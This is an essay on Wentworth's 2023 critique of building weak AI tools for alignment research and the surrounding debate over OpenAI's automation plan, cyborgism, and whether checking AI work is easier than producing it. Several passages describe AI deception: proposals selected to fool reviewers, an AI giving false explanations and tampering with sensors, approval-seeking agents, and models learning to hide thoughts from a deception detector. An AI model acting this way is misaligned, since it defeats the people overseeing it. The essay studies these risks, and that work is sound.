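# Wentworth's "Why Not Just... Build Weak AI Tools For AI Alignment Research?" and the debate about AI-assisted alignment research

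## Plans to speed up alignment research with AI, 2022 to early 2023

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what people want. Around 2022, a number of alignment researchers began to plan for AI to take over part of this work, or at least speed it up. In "Why Not Just... Build Weak AI Tools For AI Alignment Research?", a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth criticized the way most people were going about it. Wentworth is an independent researcher who works on theoretical questions, such as what an agent is in mathematical terms. A weak AI tool, as his title uses the term, is a system that helps a researcher while the human still does the main thinking, as with a search engine.

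In 2020 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. GPT-3 and its successors could write passable prose and code. Alignment research consists largely of prose and code, so people hoped these models could speed it up.

Alignment research is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basic concepts, methods or what would count as progress. Publishing more papers per year is therefore a less clear gain than it would be in a settled field, because people may disagree about whether the papers address the right problems.

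The other complication is that the tasks a tool doesn't speed up limit how much faster research can go. If a fraction *p* of a researcher's time goes on tasks that a tool makes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster (Amdahl's law). For example, if writing and coding take a fifth of the week and the tool makes them ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.22. An infinitely fast tool would only raise that to 1.25. The benefit of a tool therefore depends largely on where the bottlenecks in alignment research are, and the people making plans in 2022 did not all agree on that.

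### Handing the research to AI

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, thought the field had more promising ideas and projects than researchers to pursue them. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike (2022) proposed building an AI system just well enough aligned to speed up alignment research, using it to work out how to align a more capable system, and going on from there, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. A minimal viable product, in startup jargon, is the simplest version of a product that does the job. The first system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because a machine can work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. Leike asked what the best of a hundred alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. If the plan works, an organization can make progress on alignment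 by buying more computing power.

Someone has to pick out the best of the million. Leike answered that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it, and most of the later argument depends on that claim.

In August 2022 the proposal became OpenAI's policy. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out three lines of work, each meant to make up for what the previous one lacks. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. OpenAI had used this to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred its answers to those of an ordinary language model a hundred times larger, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human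 feedback.

This method relies on people to tell good answers from bad ones. When the work is too hard for them to check, a model may learn to give them the answers they want to hear. So OpenAI also planned to train models that help people evaluate. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The model's comments helped even with summaries that other people had written to be plausible but wrong.

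OpenAI planned to have models do alignment research once evaluation had improved, with human researchers spending more and more of their effort on reviewing it. The stated goal was to "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research." OpenAI thought language models suited to this because they learn a great deal about human values from the internet and do not pursue their own goals by default. They also do not need unrestricted internet access, since researchers can phrase many of the tasks as text or code. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were not yet capable enough.

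The plan listed several ways it could fail. AI help with evaluation could amplify subtle biases in the AI assistant. The hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to engineering a training signal, the plan's main focus. The least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without better alignment than anyone has, in which case the bootstrapping could not start. Leike had named another risk in the earlier post. A system that speeds up empirical alignment research will probably speed up other machine learning research too, because most of the hours in empirical alignment research go to the same activities. He thought machine learning would be automated anyway, so his project might not change the overall pace.

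Critics focused on the reviewing step. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that selecting for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. Another illustrated this with invented numbers. In the example, 2^200 of all 10,000-bit texts look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, but only 2^100 of those would work. A system that picks at random among the promising-looking ones succeeds with probability 2^−100. Selecting harder for how promising a proposal looks does not help, so the other 100 bits of selection toward truth have to come from somewhere else.

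A defender of the plan replied that the same count applies to human authors, and nobody concludes from it that human research is almost all persuasive rubbish. The defender argued that faking good work is easier than doing it when the evaluation is short, but that doing it soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and informed critics are looking for holes. The critics answered that a human researcher can inspect the reasoning behind a proposal as well as the proposal, and that an AI could fake a readable line of reasoning too. Leike thought it unlikely that unaided humans could tell all the good proposals from the bad, but hoped that humans with AI assistance could. Nobody in the thread doubted that checking is much easier than inventing in mathematics. One critic explained this by saying that mathematics, like the better-understood parts of physics, has precise formulations of the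 things it studies, which alignment does not have yet. If that is right, the preparadigmatic state of alignment hurts the plan directly, because reviewers have no standard to review against.

Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, was more hopeful about checking. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and its best-known pessimist. Christiano expected AI systems to generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes, in a small way, well before any system could double the pace of AI research. By the time one could, he thought, AI would also be greatly speeding up alignment research. He appealed to experience in research and development, where he found verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." But he agreed with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make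 no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to whatever is most tractable. This weakens the case for speeding up the field as it stands, since much of what speeds up will be the tractable work.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they saw as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. In a statement that their co-worker Rob Bensinger wrote up, they still praised the company for publishing a plan, because writing a plan down requires an organization to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can find the flaws. OpenAI kept its approach and in July 2023 announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team was given four years to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike defended this plan at length in a podcast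 interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

### Cyborgism

Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous Janus (2023) proposed the main alternative in *Cyborgism*, posted that February. They wanted to use language models to extend a researcher's own thinking and leave every decision about direction to the researcher. They wrote the post partly in response to OpenAI's plan, and they disagreed with that plan even about which models to use.

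OpenAI was turning its models into assistants, but Kees and Janus wanted base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. A base model has no fixed character. Given the first half of a forum argument, it will continue the argument in the voices of the participants. It also wanders off topic, contradicts itself, loses the thread of long documents and loses track of the date. A company selling a chatbot has to treat all this as a defect. Kees and Janus argued that fixing it narrows what a user can get out of the model, because every answer then comes through one helpful personality with its own biases. They also thought the fixes were dangerous. Language models lack the goal-directedness, long-term coherence and firm grip on facts of an autonomous agent, a system that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Kees and Janus expected powerful agents, by default, to end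 up taking control of the future away from humanity. In their view, making GPT into a good research assistant means adding the abilities it lacks to be such an agent.

The alternative was for the human to supply the missing pieces. The model's erratic output then becomes an advantage, because a researcher looking for ideas can keep the best continuation and discard the rest. If one continuation in twenty contains something useful, a single try will usually disappoint, but thirty independent tries will produce at least one useful continuation about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30).

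Janus had built an interface called Loom around this. Loom keeps the text as a tree, whereas an ordinary chat window shows a single line of conversation. The user gives the model a passage and has it write several continuations, each of which becomes a branch. The user then picks one and asks for several continuations of that, usually within a paragraph. The user can abandon a branch that goes wrong, return to any earlier point and grow the tree in another direction. Janus typically generated fewer than five continuations at each step but sometimes generated a hundred or more. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

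Janus wrote very little of this text by hand, sometimes half a sentence, sometimes one word, and controlled it mainly by choosing among continuations. Picking one of eight supplies three bits of information about where the text should go (2^3 = 8), and over dozens of paragraphs those bits add up to a lot of steering. They can be compared with the 100 missing bits in the argument about OpenAI's plan. A Loom user judges the text at every paragraph, and so has more chances to notice the reasoning going wrong than a reviewer who sees only finished proposals. But the user is still choosing what looks good to them, and Janus had conceded in an earlier forum exchange that you can feel that the AI is improving your thinking without getting anything done.

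*Cyborgism* acknowledges that its evidence for how well the method worked is mostly anecdotal. The main evidence is an appendix in which Janus describes about six months of intensive work with GPT-3, starting in 2020 in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to reach the model. Janus found that the first continuation was usually far worse than what a few more tries would produce, and built a web app that ran many copies of the game in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. Loom followed once OpenAI gave Janus direct access to the model. The uses relevant to alignment include drafting forum posts from outlines, having simulated researchers criticize an idea, and generating the comments a draft might receive. It became a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT had already suggested it to Janus days or months before.

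GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" to Janus for alignment research. Janus said this was because the model was too weak and because contributing directly to alignment research is hard. The benefits were indirect. By spending hours a day with the model, Janus learned enough about how language models behave to write in 2020 about why they do better when they spell out their reasoning step by step. Most of the field recognized this only two years later. This is a real result, but it is about language models, so it gives little reason to expect the same help for someone stuck on, say, the mathematics of agency. Janus expected the next generation of models to be much more directly useful.

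The authors' list of ways to fail starts with the possibility that the work might not make much difference. They thought that speeding up what researchers already do would help only to a limited extent, and they mainly hoped to make possible kinds of thinking that nobody could do before. They also worried that they would spend their time on useless tools if they lost touch with the people using them.

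They also feared making things worse. Nearly every way to make a model more useful seems to make it more of an agent. Even a tool that leaves the steering to a human produces a record of how the human steers, and someone will be tempted to train a model on that record. Most of all, they feared that the tools would work just as well for people building more powerful AI as for alignment researchers. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that anyone can use immediately, but expected these barriers to be least effective for the most useful methods. They said they should be ready to shut the project down if the risk looked too great.

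In that earlier exchange, a commenter had already raised a worry with Janus that was closer to Wentworth's. The commenter imagined a tool that makes research ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twice as fast in directions that lead to solutions. In theory everyone would gain, because the field could move people to the slower directions, but the commenter expected researchers to go where they look productive and to treat rapid progress as evidence that a direction is promising. The commenter asked tool designers for clear arguments that their tools wouldn't cause this kind of problem. Janus replied that nobody understands research well enough to give such arguments, for AI tools or any other method, and that designers could only watch for the problem and keep the loop between tool and user short.

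Janus also held that the tools had to come from alignment researchers who do theoretical work, or from people in constant contact with them, and that ideally the user and the designer would be the same person. The tools were meant to reproduce and extend the thought processes that lead to good alignment ideas, so their designers needed to know what those processes are like. The cyborgists therefore already agreed with the complaint Wentworth would soon make about who should build the tools. Janus did not expect cyborgism to align a superintelligent AI by itself. That would take conceptual breakthroughs, which the tools were meant to help people make.

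## Wentworth's argument of March 2023

Wentworth's post starts by granting that weak AI tools are useful and could in principle speed up alignment research by a fair amount. His complaint is that nearly everyone he has heard planning such tools lacks the background to build the valuable ones, and he expects that most of them are trying to avoid the work that would give them that background.

### The wetlab startup

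Wentworth argued by analogy with a startup that wants to make tools for biologists to use in wetlabs, where people handle cells and chemicals. None of the founders has done much wetlab research, and he guessed that this makes them about ten times less likely to build a product that helps biologists a lot. They might still make money by switching to another business, selling a bad product to managers who never have to use it, or selling a slightly useful one very cheaply.

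Wentworth's factor of ten already assumes that the inexperienced founders run plenty of user studies and use every technique for separating what users say matters from what does matter to them. For inexperienced founders who skip all this, he put the loss at a factor of 100 to 1,000. If experienced founders succeed one time in ten (an invented figure), inexperienced ones succeed one time in 100 if they study their users, and between one time in 1,000 and one in 10,000 if they don't. The ratios are guesses, and Wentworth cited no data on startups.

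One commenter found the argument broadly compelling but thought a factor of ten was too high. The commenter guessed that inexperience makes founders 30–80% less likely to succeed, which is a factor of about 1.4 to 5. The commenter also listed some products that had sped up research, including coding assistants, word processors, Google Scholar, Excel and the statistics program Stata. Most of these are general-purpose, so their makers can't have had deep knowledge of every field that uses them.

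The commenter called this evidence terrible because it consists of whatever came to mind, and a tool that transformed one small field probably wouldn't have come to mind. Some of the evidence also fits Wentworth's view, since the people who build coding assistants are programmers and have plenty of experience with the work they are trying to speed up.

The list may be better evidence of how much tools help than of who should build them. The commenter guessed that Google Scholar, or all the mathematical software together, might make research 1.3 to 2 times faster, and couldn't think of any single product that made it three times faster. To check bigger claims, the commenter suggested asking whether you would get more done in nine hours without the tool or in three hours with it.

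### The hard problems

Wentworth set two conditions for a valuable alignment tool. It has to help with the hard parts of the problem, not only the parts where researchers can see what is going on and improve things by trial and error. It also has to help align strong AI. He considered tricks that fail under slight optimization pressure irrelevant, because a strong AI would apply far more pressure.

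He listed seven hard problems as examples, including the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, while whatever made it behave well in training will not carry over. He described a fictional lab that trains its systems in video games and simulated environments, gets them to follow instructions and accept being shut down, and concludes that alignment was easy. The systems then become much more capable and stop behaving well. If Soares is right, a method's good results on today's systems are weak evidence that it will work on much more capable ones.

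Another is the pointers problem, which Wentworth had described in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things like trees and other people's happiness, which are parts of their own mental models of the world. The problem is to say what those things correspond to in the real world, or in an AI's very different model of it. Sometimes they correspond to nothing. If a person wants ghosts to actually be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do about that. The word "correspond" also needs a definition before anyone can build the answer into a machine.

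Wentworth wrote that most would-be tool builders have almost no experience with problems like these. He added that, as far as he could tell, people usually turn to tool-building to avoid them. His argument doesn't depend on this impression of their motives, because a builder who had never worked on the pointers problem would have the same trouble whatever the reason.

### Four tools that miss the bottleneck

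Wentworth expected most of these projects to fail by solving the wrong problem. He illustrated this with four imagined exchanges in which a builder presents a tool and he responds. The builder in each exchange understands the bottlenecks better than the one before, but Wentworth counted even the last as a failure.

The first builder made an interface that lets researchers generate random ideas with a language model. Wentworth replied, "If ever there was a thing we're not bottlenecked on, it's random ideas."

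He pointed to his older post *Everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization*, which explains why random search fails on complicated problems. Even a small footbridge has thousands of variables. With only 100 variables and two options for each, there are 2^100 possible designs, or about 10^30, so nobody will find a good one by picking designs at random. Keeping one design and trying random changes to it works better but is still very slow. If one strut in a thousand is failing, 99.9% of random changes to single struts will be to the wrong strut. An engineer looks at which strut failed and changes that one, which requires understanding how the bridge works.

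Readers of that older post objected that chip designers do use a partly random method, simulated annealing, which makes large random changes at first and smaller ones later. Wentworth agreed that such methods can work when a computer can test an enormous number of designs quickly and accurately. But someone has to write the test first, and it has to be right for every design the computer might try. Alignment does not yet have definitions precise enough to write such a test.

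A commenter on the weak-tools post disagreed with Wentworth, arguing that wildly new ideas could well be a bottleneck, especially if researchers can test or dismiss them quickly. The commenter's reasons were that alignment is preparadigmatic, so nobody knows what the best ideas will look like, and that the field mostly has a lot of similar ideas that people are fairly sure won't work. The commenter agreed that language models were no help. When asked for really unique business ideas, ChatGPT had given slightly wacky versions of existing ones. The commenter suggested that a crude program that combined words at random might do better, because its ideas would be "randomer".

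Another reader brought up the 2^100 problem. The first commenter accepted that a search has to be focused, but still thought a preparadigmatic field should be looking for more Newtons. He or she asked whether Wentworth would rather have a researcher who started a new paradigm or one who helped with his program. Wentworth said he would prefer someone with a new program, as long as they understood the problems and the constraints a solution has to meet. He added that almost everything a random generator produces violates all the known constraints. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

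I think a weaker version of the objection still holds, since Wentworth agreed that new research programs are valuable and disagreed only about where they come from. His answer also depends on researchers already knowing many of the constraints, but people in a preparadigmatic field disagree about the constraints too. A researcher who thinks some of the accepted constraints are mistaken has more reason to want ideas that ignore them.

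One reader also gave a more modest defense of random ideas, suggesting that people tend to keep thinking in the same direction and that text vaguely related to the topic could help them change it. Loom, the branching interface used in cyborgism, seemed well suited to this. The human would still choose the direction and do all the work. The reader did not expect a massive gain, and worried that someone who took the text too seriously might drift toward ideas that merely sound right.

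The second builder offers a programming environment that makes coding faster. Wentworth was more receptive to this offer and said he would try it. But coding an experiment took him hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks to months.

If an experiment takes 2 days to code and 30 days to choose, a tool that makes coding ten times faster reduces the total from 32 days to 30.2, a speedup of about 1.06 times. A tool that only doubles the speed of choosing reduces the total to 17 days, a speedup of about 1.9 times. The gap is smaller at the other end of Wentworth's ranges. With 5 days of coding and 14 of choosing, the tenfold coding tool gives a speedup of about 1.3 times.

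This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps working in the same way, but with the tool, many quick experiments might replace careful choice. At 2 days each, coding 20 hastily chosen experiments takes 40 days, which is longer than spending 30 days choosing a good one and 2 days coding it. With the tool, coding all 20 takes 4 days. If those 20 taught the researcher as much as the carefully chosen one, the work would go eight times faster (ignoring the time it takes to run the experiments and interpret the results).

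Whether 20 would be enough depends on the problem. Wentworth's argument about random search suggests that most hastily chosen experiments would miss the point, and Soares's fictional lab ran plenty of experiments and drew the wrong conclusion from them. But where an experiment clearly shows whether an idea works, faster coding could be worth a lot more than 1.06.

The third builder offers a program that proves mathematical theorems. Wentworth said this would sometimes be handy, but that most of his work was finding the right operationalizations, meaning precise definitions or measures of intuitive ideas. In the pointers problem, for example, the hard part is finding a good definition of "correspond". A prover can show that his definition doesn't let him prove what he hoped to, but not how close the definition is or which way to change it.

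**A model trained on operationalizations.** The fourth builder knows all this and has fine-tuned, or further trained, an existing language model on examples of operationalizations. Wentworth imagined looking at the examples and finding them "totally ad-hoc", put together by someone with no idea what a robust operationalization looks like. This builder has found the bottleneck but can't recognize good work on it. Wentworth called the missing knowledge relatively illegible, meaning that experts can't easily describe it or pass it on, so he thought the builder would need experience to fix the problem.

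One reader took this as a suggestion and asked whether someone should fund a curated set of good operationalizations. The reader thought that a good understanding of the philosophy of mathematics might be enough to build it, without expertise in alignment. Part of the skill is knowing what mathematics exists, which takes years to learn. As an example, the reader recalled that the researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, had worked out from scratch a lot of mathematics that already existed as imprecise probability. Another reader replied that infra-Bayesianism is significantly more general than that, but agreed that much of the mathematics alignment researchers need is already in the literature and that an AI tool that could find it would be very useful.

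This seems to me the best counterexample in the thread. A tool that took a rough description of an idea and found the relevant branch of mathematics would help with the step Wentworth said was slow, and its builders would mainly need to know mathematics. Researchers would still have to work out which definition is right, so some of the bottleneck would remain.

### How much a tool could help

Wentworth also thought that even a well-designed tool would have a limited effect, because the human still does the main thinking and can only think so fast. Google search is helpful, but it did not make research a hundred times faster. He thought a doubling of research productivity was plausible, with five to ten times at the optimistic end, and said that the more optimistic possibilities "would be a pretty big deal."

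These figures apply only to the steps that limit progress on the hard problems. He thought it was probably easier to make writing or coding five to ten times faster, but he didn't count that. In the example above, making the 30 days of choosing five times faster would cut the total from 32 days to 8, so the whole experiment would go four times faster.

Wentworth put all this in a footnote and called it a side problem. His main worry was that builders would never get near the limit because they would speed up the wrong steps. Outsourcing the thinking itself to an AI would remove this particular limit, and he discussed that plan in a companion post.

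### Do the research first

Wentworth advised people who wanted to build alignment tools to work on alignment itself for a while. Once they had made even a little progress, they would have some first-hand idea of what produces it, and could then think about tools.

How good this advice is depends on how much inexperience lowers the chance of building something valuable, which is disputed. Suppose someone has five years, and their chance of success is proportional to the time they spend building. Spending the first two years on research would lower that chance by 40%. This is well worth it if inexperience would lower the chance by 90%, as Wentworth guessed, and a mistake if it would lower it by only 30%, the low end of the commenter's range. The calculation leaves out the value of the research itself, which would favor the advice.

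Another commenter said they would rather learn what progress looks like from someone with deep knowledge of several research directions than spend five years developing intuitions of their own. The commenter also asked why, if the field has no standard measure of progress, anyone should believe that a thousand people building a thousand tools now would do worse than the same people doing research first. The lack of a standard measure is awkward for Wentworth because his advice relies on newcomers being able to tell when they have made progress.

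A builder can sometimes get the experience by finding a cofounder who has it. Wentworth thought this would be difficult in alignment, where he estimated that only a few dozen people had more than a couple of years' experience with the hard central problems. He didn't think an occasional adviser was a good substitute for a committed cofounder, so each such partnership would take one of those people away from research, at least for a time.

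He also considered building tools for preparadigmatic science in general. The builder would work in several such fields, look for shared bottlenecks and design tools to address them. Wentworth thought that speeding up core alignment research five to ten times this way would involve most of the same subproblems as reliably producing new researchers of the very top tier, such as the Nobel laureates from before the Second World War. Both require someone to notice the tacit skills of great researchers, put them into words and reproduce them in others. He suggested imagining how hard it would be to produce a thousand such laureates. He thought that Conjecture, an alignment startup, was approaching this fairly competently but underestimating the difficulty.

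The commenter who disputed the factor of ten wondered whether this part of the argument proves too much. The commenter suspected that philosophers of science and people who study research methods have discovered useful things about fields they never worked in, which would mean that first-hand experience isn't always necessary, but didn't name any examples.

### The tools Wentworth would build

Wentworth had spent about two years training researchers, and had noticed that many of their illegible skills consist of keeping track of something in their heads, as he described in *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?*. A programmer writing an algorithm keeps a rough estimate of its running time. A good writer keeps track of whether the reader is confused or bored. When mathematicians described a theorem to the physicist Richard Feynman, he would picture an object that met each condition as they stated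 it, for example a ball that changed color and grew hair. If the theorem was not true of the ball, he knew it was false.

A student watching Feynman would see him catch the error but not how he did it. Wentworth recommended asking experts what they are tracking, because they can often explain it when asked. He hypothesized that this kind of tracking accounts for most of the value of illegible skills in many fields, but didn't try to prove it.

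He would first try tools that put this information outside the researcher's head. Going by his examples, a tool could show a concrete case next to the mathematics a researcher is working on, or show which constraints matter most in a complicated problem. This would free up working memory, so the researcher could keep track of more things, and make it easier to explain their thinking to others. He warned that his guesses were probably wrong in many ways. He advised builders to choose one person or a handful, focus on making them much more productive, and use their quick feedback to correct the first guesses.

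These tools would help anyone who does mathematics or solves complicated problems, so they are general-purpose, like most of the products on the commenter's list. They are also in slight tension with the wetlab argument. If experts can easily explain what they track once someone asks, a builder with no alignment experience could ask them too, and good user studies might recover more of the missing knowledge than Wentworth's factor of ten implies. The builder would still have to judge which answers were worth turning into a tool.

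## Replies from tool builders and the dispute over checking AI's work, 2023 to 2025

Some of the people building these tools agreed with Wentworth's advice. One builder who replied under the post had released a dataset of alignment texts and was surveying researchers about the tools they wanted. This builder had spent six months on direct alignment research in the MATS training program and didn't think that was long enough. The builder now planned to keep doing research and build tools for whatever slowed it down, so that every tool would have at least one real user.

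The builder chose projects by imagining how someone might solve alignment and asking which tools would speed up the crucial steps. The target was a speedup of at least ten times or, failing that, a few specific breakthroughs. This was very ambitious, since ten times was the top of Wentworth's optimistic range. The builder had not worked out when to give up if the tools didn't help much.

Readers suggested a few designs besides the tool for finding existing mathematics. One reader proposed a program that takes a description of a concept, with a few examples, and returns its type signature, meaning the kinds of things it takes as input and returns as output. For the pointers problem, the program might output a signature in which "correspond" takes a concept from a person's model of the world and returns a set of concepts from the AI's model. The same reader proposed a tool that would show which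 combinations of requirements a plan can meet, for example the first and second but not the third. Both tools would spare researchers from keeping track of these things in their heads, as Wentworth wanted.

The same reader thought that tools for abstract mathematics were less dangerous than most, because the AI wouldn't have to think about how to design or train better AI. That partly answers the cyborgists' fear of helping the people who build more powerful systems, though only for theoretical work. The person who suggested the mathematics finder had doubts about AI research tools in general. They saw no fundamental reason why such tools couldn't help research enormously, but thought this was harder to achieve than it looked.

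### The ignorant client

Wentworth posted *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* the same month, which discusses having an AI do the research itself rather than building tools for researchers.

Wentworth started from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this (on a flat sheet, no more than two lines can all be perpendicular to one another), but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thought outsourcing usually goes like this when the client couldn't have done the thinking themselves. He argued that people who hand alignment research to an AI would be the client, "and probably a very ignorant one."

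Such a client may misread the answer. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model writes text likely to follow that question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss then trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to foresee this mistake, but he expected the mistakes made in practice to be subtler.

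The client also can't pick a good expert. Wentworth quoted the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that people without taste can't hire a great designer because they can't tell from a portfolio who is great. With an AI, the client chooses which behavior to train or prompt. If the people rating a model's answers can't tell expert alignment research from confident nonsense, their ratings won't reliably train it to produce expert research.

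Engineers often deal with what they don't know by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This fails if the client thinks everything went well, as the client does in all of Wentworth's examples.

He considered whether a better interface could help. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. A little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever fixed the problem. An interface for a language model could likewise remind users that the model's words may not match reality. But the designer has to know which mistakes users are likely to make, and in alignment that takes expertise.

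Wentworth had raised the same difficulty about tools, but the outsourcing post extends it to the people who use the AI. A user who doesn't understand alignment won't know whether the AI has done the right work, so a lab can't solve the problem just by having experts build the system.

Wentworth again recommended learning more about alignment, especially about aligning systems much smarter than people. He didn't expect anyone to become a real expert soon, since there were no such systems to test ideas on. But he thought partial knowledge would help. In his example, a boss who had thought about ways AI could fail besides deception would be somewhat more likely to catch the mistake.

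### Is checking easier than finding?

One commenter objected that the argument "proves way too much" because most white-collar jobs consist of thinking that someone else has outsourced. The commenter said outsourcing works because it is often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it. Christiano and Leike had made the same point in 2022.

Wentworth replied that outsourcing usually succeeds for other reasons. The client could have done the work, or only needs it to look good to non-experts, or is buying something standardized, like a simple will. Placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. The commenter pointed out that nobody, including Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, could design an iPhone alone. Wentworth said the test was whether a leader could have done any single piece of the work. He guessed that Steve Jobs could, and that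 this was a major reason Apple had made nothing comparable since Cook took over. A reader who sided with Wentworth thought he was overstating this a little.

Wentworth's other example was an uncle in the septic business who had hired someone to write an app to keep track of customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. A commenter said you don't need to know how to code to see that. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't tell which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to keep paying developers to build the whole app until he found a good one.

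Here the client did see the failure, but the cost stopped him from trying again. AI makes trying again cheap, which favors Leike's plan of generating a huge number of ideas and keeping the best. That plan would probably work for the app, but in alignment research the bugs may be much harder to see.

Leike had explained under *A minimal viable product for alignment* that a reviewer who rejects good proposals does little harm, because the AI can write more, but that accepting bad ones is serious. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 would work. A reviewer who rejects all the bad ones and 99% of the good ones will accept one proposal in a million, and that one will work. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones looks much better, but fewer than 1% of the proposals they accept will work, however many the AI writes.

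Another commenter on the outsourcing post argued that ignorant clients can buy very difficult things if success is easy to see. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see astronauts land on the moon, so he could have offered a prize for a moon landing. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody in his time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. The commenter argued that it doesn't matter whether a human or an AI finds a solution to alignment if people can check it, and that people have no reason to trust even a human's solution if they can't.

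Wentworth answered that as people come to understand alignment better, they can check more of an AI's work and safely delegate more to it. On this view, human research comes first even if AI eventually does most of the work.

The commenter replied that people could already use AI to propose ways of checking, and tried it on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, in which an AI guards a diamond and its owners want it to report truthfully what it knows even if something has fooled the cameras. ChatGPT suggested having the AI explain its actions and comparing the explanations with the sensor data. When the commenter asked how an untrustworthy AI could defeat this, its answer included false explanations and tampering with the sensors. The commenter didn't claim that any of this was new, and another reader thought it illustrated Wentworth's point. That seems right, because comparing explanations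 with sensor data doesn't help if the sensors can't be trusted.

Another commenter made a more careful case for outsourcing, arguing that if today's alignment researchers would succeed with much more time, they would also be reasonably likely to succeed with many roughly human-level AIs. This could fail if the later research needs skills that today's researchers lack, and so can't assess. The commenter also wanted people to do alignment research now, partly to be better placed to automate it, which is close to Wentworth's advice.

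A later review of the outsourcing post complained that it hardly engages with the principle that validating an idea is easier than generating it. The reviewer wrote that if the principle were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution, and did not think this was the case.

But the reviewer accepted much of the rest. Training an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible should reduce misunderstandings, but developers would still have to know that the training carries over to alignment research, where they can't test the answers reliably. A reckless company might also ask its AI about alignment and follow reckless advice. The reviewer thought outsourcing could be somewhat useful to a cautious developer who moved one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build.

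An exchange about cryptography under Leike's 2022 post helps explain how both sides can have a point. One participant said there was basically no question that recognizing a good encryption system is easier than inventing one. Another asked how long it had taken to learn what a good one looks like. Before anyone could design AES, the widely used encryption standard, cryptographers had to discover the attacks it would need to withstand. The second participant guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps 10% as much effort as acquiring it, and added that even then nobody knew how to prove AES secure. If checking a new candidate is easy because a field has spent decades learning how to check, it may not be easy in a field that hasn't done so yet.

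### Clymer's answer to "garbage in, garbage out"

In the comments on a post by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a hypothetical about Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the field. In 2020, the foundation wants an AI that will tell it honestly whether it has any basis for expecting human-level AI around 2050. It can train the AI only on the foundation's own writing. When it runs essay contests to find its mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who says that the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. Yudkowsky asked how an AI that learns from those judgments could ever tell the foundation it was wrong. He said his own institute would have the same trouble.

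Clymer replied to this worry in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025), where he called it "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributed it to both Yudkowsky and Wentworth. He proposed grading how an AI reaches its opinions. Human graders would score whether it changes its mind appropriately in response to new evidence and whether it points out the important uncertainties, which they can do without knowing the right answer.

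The graders do need to avoid rewarding answers they already agree with, so developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong views. Clymer's example was how student loan policies will affect university enrollment, rather than whether guns should be legal. A company would train several such agents in slightly different ways. When it had to make a decision, such as whether to release a model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate and give a combined answer. Clymer compared the graders to sweepers in curling, who help the stone along but don't place it on the target.

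He proposed to test the agents by training them without data from after 2020, then checking whether they make better forecasts than people and discover important results that came later. Forecasts are a good test because they can be checked against what happened. Discovering later results is a weaker test for alignment, because the "important results" would be ones that researchers have come to accept, so an agent that shared the field's mistakes could pass.

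The plan also requires agents that mostly try to do their job and keep trying once the work becomes too hard for humans to grade. An agent that only wants human approval would appear truth-seeking during training but become less so later. Clymer called this the main weakness of his proposal. He hoped that agents would watch one another for signs of this problem, and wanted researchers to focus on detecting and preventing it in systems of about human ability.

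Commenters on his earlier post had questioned whether they could. If developers use a detector to catch an AI planning to deceive them, then train the AI to stop having such thoughts, it may learn to hide them instead, and the developers won't know which has happened. One reply was to use the detector only to choose between training methods and never to train on its output. This is like holding back test data in ordinary model training, and it gives the AI much less opportunity to learn to fool the detector. This approach doesn't help with deception that the detector would have missed anyway.

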